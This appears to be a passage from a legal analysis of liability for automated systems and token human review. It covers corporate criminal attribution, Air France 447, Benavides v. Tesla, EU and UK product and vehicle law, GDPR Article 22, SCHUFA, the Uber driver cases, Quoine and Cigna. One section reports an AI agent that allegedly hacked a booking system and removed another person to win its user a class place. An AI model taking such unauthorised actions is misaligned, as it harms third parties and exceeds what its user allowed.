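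Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 26 December 2023, a company has been guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. In 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a clause extending this test to criminal offences generally. Anyone applying the test has to check which version was in force on the date of the offence.

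It could be fraud if the head of payments tried to win clients' business by telling them that an officer could stop any faulty batch, knowing this was false. A court might not regard the head of payments as the firm's directing mind, but could well regard them as a senior manager. If the head of payments merely failed to compare the two figures, there would be no fraud to attribute to the firm under either test.

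Both tests look for one sufficiently senior person who committed the offence. They work badly when several people each made a smaller mistake, as happened on the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. In March 1987 it left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked the company for a light on the bridge to show the doors' position, but there was none. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge directed the jury to acquit it. English law did not allow the prosecution to add up several people's failures, and no single person was both guilty alone and senior enough to represent the company.

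Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty of an offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death in the United Kingdom and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. The way senior managers ran those activities must be a substantial part of the breach. A jury can therefore consider the failures of several managers together. The Act does not apply to financial losses.

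American federal courts have sometimes combined what individual employees knew to decide what their company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. An appeals court accepted that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them.

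Treating a company as knowing everything its departments know is fair when the company should have brought that knowledge together, as when one department has the trial results and another has the system's timings. But combined knowledge cannot show that anyone meant to do harm, and a large company will always hold scattered facts that look damning when a prosecutor later puts them together.

### Air France Flight 447

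On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. About four hours into the flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

The speed readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed and slowed until its wings could not support it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 s. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below the computer's valid range and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed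 to bring the problem back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Unlike the payments officer, the pilots had a real chance to prevent the outcome. The recommended response was to keep the nose angle and engine power at set values until the speed readings returned. France's accident investigators concluded that the crew had mishandled the sensor problem and put the aircraft into the stall, but also found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Airbus and Air France already knew that sensors of this type could ice up, and the airline's first replacement sensors had arrived six days before the crash.

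Elish uses the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone. The criminal courts have disagreed about whether the companies' own failures amounted to manslaughter. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeals court ordered a trial. At that trial even the prosecutors asked for an acquittal, and in April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some careless errors but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

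The 2023 judgment shows how demanding that standard is when the alleged fault is an omission. Suppose better training would have given the crew an 80% chance of recovering. Better training would then probably have prevented the accident, but a court that required certainty would still have to acquit. The pilots' mistakes made certainty harder to reach, because a well-trained crew might have made them too.

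The prosecutors appealed and changed their position. After an eight-week trial in 2025, the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter on 21 May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. It also reports that the court described a wider chain of causes than the accident report, which had focused on the pilots.

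The court held the companies solely culpable, according to Claims Journal, and the president of the victims' association said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". The court's finding is about blame and does not rule out that the pilots' actions contributed to the crash.

The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter. Insurance Journal notes that this is a few minutes' revenue for either company. The fine therefore does not show how serious the court thought the fault was compared with that of other companies.

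Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus (2026) argued that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own earlier submissions. A lawyer for the families said there could be another full trial of the evidence if the court finds fault with the judgment.

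## How civil liability is divided

While a criminal court decides whether to convict each defendant, a civil court decides who pays for a loss and can divide it between several parties. English courts were once much less willing to divide a loss, and one of their old rules seems to put all of it on whoever acted last.

### The last clear chance

In the early nineteenth century, a person whose carelessness had helped cause an accident could usually recover no damages. *Davies v Mann* (1842) softened this rule. The owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it on a public road, where a fast-moving wagon ran it over. The court let the owner recover because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey with ordinary care. Lawyers later turned the decision into a general rule that whoever had the last clear chance to avoid the harm bore the loss.

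Like the wagon's driver, the duty officer in the payment case was the last person to act. But the driver could have slowed down, whereas the officer could not have stopped the batch after the alert. A late click can never be a last clear chance, because by then the action can no longer be stopped. At most, it suggests that the person missed an earlier chance, as the Tempe operator did.

In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916), the defendant had itself removed the last chance to avoid the accident. A man riding in a cart entered a level crossing without looking and was killed by an electric railway car. The driver saw the cart and braked early enough that a working brake would have stopped the car, but the company had sent it out with a defective one. The company argued that its driver therefore had no last chance to prevent the collision, so the claim should fail because of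 the dead man's carelessness. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Canada, rejected this argument. By the same reasoning, if the time allowed for review is too short for anyone to use, the officer is not liable, but the vendor cannot rely on the lack of time as a defence.

The last clear chance rule works badly even when the operator had a chance to prevent the harm, because it ignores whoever made that chance so small. In the Tempe crash, it would put the whole loss on the operator and none on Uber, which had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. Most legal systems now divide the loss by shares of fault instead. Parliament made this change for England in 1945. The supreme courts of Florida and California made it in 1973 and 1975, and dropped last clear chance as a separate rule. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still bar most careless claimants from recovering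 damages and keep last clear chance as an exception, so an investigator has to check which law applies.

English courts divide liability without a formula, considering both how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how much it contributed to the damage. A person should therefore bear no share of the liability for a click that contributed nothing, however slow they were to make it.

### Acting in a sudden emergency

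Some operators did have time to act but chose badly. Courts judge a person in a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would have done in the same emergency, with as little time to think. In *Jones v Boyce* (1816), a passenger jumped from a coach that seemed about to overturn, and broke his leg. He would have been safe if he had stayed in his seat, but he could still recover damages from the coach's owner because jumping had been reasonable at the time.

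Suppose the officer had 11.5 seconds, saw alerts on two queues at once and held the wrong one. That may be a reasonable mistake in so little time.

The lenient standard does not protect people who carelessly created the emergency, such as a driver who looks up from a phone to find a wall ahead. It gives less protection to someone whose job is to deal with emergencies, because a court can expect a trained officer to know where the Hold button is. The vendor and the committee can't rely on it at all, because they had plenty of time to make their decisions.

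### Claims against the other parties

In negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The obvious grounds for a claim are the vendor's short window and the committee's approval. A claim based on the use of three queues would fail because a single queue would not have prevented the loss.

Common-law courts often refuse to impose a duty of care for financial loss that involves no injury or property damage, unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. A client who lost money would therefore usually sue the firm for breach of contract, and the firm would sue the vendor under the contract between them.

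An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The client can therefore sue the firm without suing the head of payments personally. Showing that the officer did nothing wrong does not clear the firm by itself, because the firm is also liable for wrongs by its other employees. It is not normally liable for wrongs by the vendor, which is an independent contractor.

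In theory, an employer that has paid for an employee's negligence can sometimes recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had reversed into his own father. British insurers then agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

Under product liability, a designer can be liable without proof of carelessness, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving that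 design out made the product not reasonably safe. A stop button that nobody can press in time could fail both tests, since buyers expect it to stop something and the designer could have used an approval gate. But product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would probably not cover the lost payment.

### Who pays the 2.4 million

Suppose the lost 2.4 million euros belonged to a client, and a court finds that everyone involved owed the client a duty of care. The batch was faulty because a data company supplied the wrong account numbers, and the client did not check a payment list that the firm sent it. The court assigns 40% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the firm, 20% to the data company, 10% to the client and 0% to the officer.

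The client bears its own 10%, or 0.24 million, and can recover the other 2.16 million. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the client can demand the whole 2.16 million from any one defendant, who can then claim contribution from the others. If every defendant can pay, the final result is the same under both rules. If the vendor is insolvent and pays nothing, the rule makes a large difference because it determines whether the client or the other defendants bear the vendor's share.

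| Who bears the loss (million euros) | Everyone can pay | Vendor insolvent, several liability | Vendor insolvent, joint and several liability | Vendor insolvent, its share spread over everyone at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Vendor | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.296 | 1.20 |
| Data company | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.864 | 0.80 |

In the fourth column, the firm and the data company split the vendor's 0.96 million in the ratio 30 to 20. The last column follows a compromise that some American states use, in which the client also takes part of the missing share.

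Defendants object that joint and several liability can make a company with 5% of the fault pay almost all the damages because the others have no money. This is unfair, but under several liability the claimant bears the unpaid share instead, and the claimant is often less to blame than any defendant. The objection is stronger when the claimant was also careless, which is the reason for dividing the unpaid share among the remaining parties at fault, including the claimant.

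A wrong finding against the officer would also cost the firm money, because the firm pays the officer's share as employer. If the court moved 10% of the fault from the vendor to the officer, the firm would pay 240,000 euros that the vendor would otherwise owe. Vendors therefore have a financial reason to argue that the operator should have been faster, which gives employers a reason to keep timing records that prove otherwise.

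Contracts can change these figures too. If the vendor's contract with the firm capped the vendor's liability at 100,000 euros, the firm might be unable to recover more than that from it, but the cap would not bind the client. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit makes the same point about AI vendors and adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a party that controlled the system in practice.

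### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

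The times below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, except the second, which is calculated from the distance and speed in the court's order.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 66 s | The screen warns that cruise control will not brake while the driver is overriding it |
| About 11 s | At 62 mph, the car is 1,000 feet from the junction, which an attentive driver could see clearly |
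| While McGee reaches down | The car detects a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gives no audible warning and does not brake |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot switches itself off and shows a visual alert |

The order is inconsistent about the last alert, because a footnote elsewhere describes the driver as receiving no alerts in the final 66 s. Even if the alert appeared, it would have come too late for most drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent takeovers took 2.25 s on average. But McGee's job was to watch the road, and he admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. His position was therefore much closer to the Tempe operator's than to the payments officer's.

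The parties also agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Under a strict last-clear-chance rule, that might have ended the case. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes and that a defendant's conduct need not be the main one. She let a jury decide the claims of defective design and failure to warn, and dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025).

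The evidence against Tesla concerned decisions made long before those five seconds. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them use it on roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had triggered 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use or give him more training. McGee knew he was responsible for driving but testified that he had expected the car to avoid a crash.

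In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury valued the loss suffered by Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's loss at $70 million, for a total of $129 million. Tesla's 33% share is $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had settled separately with the plaintiffs, but a Florida jury can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such cases in 2006, so Tesla does not have to cover his $86.43 million share. Under the older rule, the plaintiffs could also have sought that money from Tesla, minus what they had received in the settlement.

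Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the plaintiffs' experts were speculating. The plaintiffs had answered the first argument that Cadillac already kept its Super Cruise system from operating outside the roads it was designed for. Both sides may be right, since a car that could not have stopped at 62 mph might still have kept Autopilot from switching on. The plaintiffs' case is weaker on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. One of their experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. The judge required only enough evidence that a defect had more likely than not been a substantial factor.

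Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In its motion two months earlier, Tesla had said the court found no bad faith in how Tesla handled the data.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026.

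That month several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such verdicts punish companies for adding safety features. It also warns that features the plaintiffs wanted have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for something that isn't there and cause a collision behind it. This is a fair objection to automatic braking, but a much weaker one to restricting where Autopilot works.

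The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on such awards, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The award implies that the jury found one of these, but the jury gave no reasons. In 2025 a Florida appeals court had already rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

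The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged. Three times Tesla's own share is $127.71 million. If the court bases the limit on Tesla's share, the jury's decision to assign part of the fault to the driver would also reduce Tesla's punitive damages by about $72 million.

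An operator's share of the fault can matter even more when the operator sues. Since 2023, Florida has barred most claimants who are more than 50% at fault from recovering anything. A driver who was hurt in a similar crash today and found 67% at fault would get nothing from the carmaker.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Legislators can decide in advance who is responsible for an automated system, instead of leaving the decision to a jury. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how it drives.

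The car may signal the person to take over, but it must allow a transition period, and the immunity continues until that period ends or the person takes control. To be authorised, the car must also be able to deal safely with someone who never responds. A driver who gets half a second's warning therefore does not become responsible just because the system has switched off, though the protection still depends on how long the transition period is.

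The immunity applies to criminal offences, not compensation, and the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and for driving badly after taking over. The think tank interface describes the Act as moving liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers, but the car's insurer is the first to pay compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured when an insured car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective or that the driver reacted too slowly.

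The 2024 Act became law that May, but most of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the scheme is in operation, a British driver using an assistance system like Autopilot remains the driver and cannot rely on the immunity.

### The new European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An investigator therefore needs to know when the product went on the market, which may be years before the accident.

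A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. To help claimants who cannot inspect the software, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates.

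Under the directive, when a defect and a third party's mistake both cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation. If the directive had governed the Key Largo crash and a court had found the same defects, Tesla would have owed the victims all of their compensatory damages and could then have tried to recover part from McGee. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation, so a court may award less when the injured person is the operator and was careless.

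The payments firm could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover lost payments. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that is not used exclusively for work; and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

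### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the payment case, if California law applied and the software counted as AI, the vendor could not argue in its defense that the software released the batch on its own.

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new liability. A claimant must still prove a claim such as negligence, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The vendor could therefore still argue that the officer should have pressed sooner, and the timing evidence would be needed to rebut this. AB 316 may even encourage that argument, because a defendant who can no longer blame the machine has more reason to blame a person.

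### Liability for AI agents

Software agents raise the same questions with more parties involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Because the agent chose how to get him a place, the user may never have had a chance to object.

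Lawfare published an argument for placing liability on developers. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they are usually best able to prevent harm, and they can spread the cost through their prices. The argument is strongest when the fault is in the model, such as a tendency to hack a website to finish an errand. It is weaker when a business removes the approval step from a cautious agent, since the developer may never know about the change.

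*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead puts liability on whoever runs the model, whether that is Google or someone using a downloaded model at home. It presents this as a way to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by using open models. This liability would also give deployers a reason to demand safer models and keep a working approval gate. But a private user may be unable to pay for serious harm or to inspect the model they downloaded, and compulsory insurance would solve only the first problem.

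If developers and deployers were jointly liable, the victim could recover damages from either, and the two would divide the cost according to what each controlled. This suits cases where the human clicked too late, because the developer may have set how long the person had to veto the action, and the deployer may have given that person too many alerts to watch.

A separate dispute is whether liability should require carelessness. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that agents produce outcomes that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate. Under negligence law, a company might argue that it could not have foreseen an agent's particular action. It would have a much weaker excuse for failing to foresee that a person needs more than a few seconds to stop an action. Strict liability would make the foreseeability argument irrelevant, but it would also hold companies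 liable when they had taken every reasonable precaution.

More liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of lawsuits gives leading AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks. Boeing's slow-response test shows how damaging a record of such an investigation can become. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need to check developers' work beforehand. Regulators could require companies to run response-time trials and publish the results, so that a company would gain nothing by not running them.

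Existing law leaves much of the division of civil liability unsettled. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. A vendor may therefore be directly liable for a task its customer delegated. When consumers delegate tasks, Frankfurt Kurnit expects liability to depend partly on how much authority they gave the agent and what confirmations its workflow included. A confirmation that appeared after the purchase would be poor evidence that the consumer had authorized it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

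The gaps in liability law are wider when several software agents interact. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that laws such as AB 316 assume a simple chain from developer to deployer to user. If one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent agree on a ruinous order, each company may blame the other's software. She wants legislators to require systems that trace agents' actions, and to do so before courts have to improvise. For a late click, the records would have to show which agent committed the money, when that commitment became impossible to cancel, and whether any person had received a warning by then.

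## When the law looks past the human step

Under some laws, a court or regulator disregards a human step that had no real influence on a decision and treats the decision as made earlier, by the software or by whoever set it up.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is an online credit application refused without any human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

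Three exceptions allow a solely automated decision: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way out, because an organisation could pay someone to sign whatever the software produces. European guidelines, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, rule this out. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture". (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is the Dutch data protection authority.)

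Article 22 therefore requires more than an approval gate. A clerk who signs every refusal without reading it is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the refusals legally count as solely automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only informed its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

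The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumer loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. On those facts, SCHUFA, the scoring agency, had made a decision about OQ, the loan applicant, before anyone at the bank acted.

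The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank generally would not have had it.

The judgment is narrower than it may seem. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many might not qualify. The CJEU did not rule out that the bank had also made a decision. It also did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law, because German law might have authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted this, since the German provision covers the use of scores but not their calculation.

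The finding also concerned only low scores, which matters when applying the test. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with low scores. Its staff approve only 2 of those 100, but refuse 300 of the 900 applicants with good scores because of their income. The staff changed the result for only 2% of applicants with low scores, although they departed from the score in 302 cases overall, or about 30%, which could look like independent judgement.

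### The drivers in Amsterdam

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which people did review the software's output. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal rules required them to look at other facts too.

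The court ruled for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The AI Incident Database quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. Both the database and the barristers' chambers Fountain Court quote the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews.

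The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made human intervention sufficiently plausible. But an interview shows only that an employee had a chance to learn something new, not that anything the driver said could have changed the outcome. A company that interviewed drivers briefly and then always followed its software would pass the same test.

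The ruling was one of three linked judgments on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the Ola case, in which drivers sought information about the company's "fraud probability score" and the profile it kept of their earnings.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

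Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account without human review. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October 2026 that there was no final court decision.

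Part of this dispute is about human review that comes after an automated action has taken effect. If software suspends a driver on Monday and an employee reviews the case on Wednesday, the employee may prevent a permanent ban but had no influence on the suspension, which has already cost the driver two days' income.

### The British test and the regulators' guidance

Britain has replaced Article 22 with its own version in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying kinds of involvement that do or do not count.

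The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as calling it a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British company may now automate many more significant decisions if it informs people and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A token human step triggers these duties but does not usually make the decision unlawful.

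The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), its criteria for meaningful human involvement include whether a person reviews the decision while it can still be changed. A late click fails that criterion, however carefully the person considered the decision. Inside Privacy adds that designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement by itself. If it did, every automated decision would qualify, because people design all such systems.

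The Dutch guidance, which the authority released for consultation in March 2025 and completed that July, covers working conditions in more detail. The authority set no minimum time for a review, because a reasonable amount of time depends on the decision, but it considers an intervention less meaningful when the reviewer has less time. Reviewers should be able to consider facts that the software did not use, and they need real authority to overrule it. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that the software has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system.

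Formal authority can also fail because people are afraid to use it. The guidance cites research on Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system would record any change they made. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), nobody had reviewed the disputed transactions, so the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

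Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the market data that its trading program needed, and most of the usual orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether on their behalf to close their positions. Almost all the remaining offers to sell were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, around 250 times the market rate.

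B2C2's programmer had set that price in advance as a fallback for when the program lacked enough market data to calculate one. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void or could be set aside because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. The court looked at the programmer's knowledge, since programs don't know anything. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had focused on what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. The appeal judges extended the period up to the time of the contract, so that a programmer who learned of a problem later could not ignore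 it and leave the program running.

The programmer had not foreseen Quoine's failure, and four of the five judges held that the contracts were binding. They also doubted that the buyers' mistake could undo the contracts, since it concerned how the exchange would work and not their terms. Quoine reversed the trades after they had become binding, so the reversal itself was the breach.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought judges should adapt the law of mistake to trades that nobody considers when they happen. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. The trades were priced at 250 times the market rate, so the answer was plainly yes, and he would have let the buyers out of the contracts.

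Mance's approach prevents a trader from keeping a huge windfall just because nobody was watching. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed sale will stand, but less protection when a programmer has thought very little about what could go wrong. A court applying the majority's approach has to take seriously what the programmer should have known, because otherwise the programmer's ignorance would be an advantage.

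### The Cigna litigation

Cigna customers sued the insurer in federal court in California in 2023, after ProPublica reported that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. The customers cite how little time the doctors spent to argue that they did not review the claims in any real sense, and that an algorithm called PxDx had decided them.

Cigna disputes that its doctors skipped the examination. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests.

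The customers' health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the lawsuit against Cigna but let others continue, holding that the customers had plausibly alleged that leaving this decision to an algorithm conflicted with the plans' wording. Because the judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, the ruling did not establish how long any doctor spent on a claim or whether Cigna owes anyone money.

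If the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, it is strong evidence that the doctors denied most of the claims without opening the patient's file. A doctor might recognise an obvious billing error in a second or two, but could not read a file and weigh a medical question in that time. At that average, the doctors together would have spent 100 hours on the 300,000 denials. No more than 2% of the claims can have received a full minute each, even if the doctors spent no time on the others.

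### What counts as an empty step

None of these rules applies directly to the payment case, though their reasoning can still apply by analogy. Article 22 and its British replacement protect individuals, while the faulty batch cost a firm or its client money. *Quoine* concerns whether contracts are binding, and the Cigna lawsuit depends on the wording of health plans.

| Rule | Evidence that matters most | The payment case, by analogy |
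|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How often people depart from the software's output | The release at 8 s was the decision, because nothing the officer did could alter it |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | What reviewers knew, and how they influenced the result | The firm would have to explain what the officer contributed, and could not |
| British test, with the draft guidance | Whether review happens while the outcome can still change | The press at 11 s does not count as involvement |
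| *Quoine* | What the programmer knew up to the time of the transaction | The vendor's knowledge of response times matters, and the officer's ignorance does not |
| Cigna lawsuit | Time per case, compared with what the company promised | If the firm had promised clients that an officer could stop faulty batches, it broke that promise |

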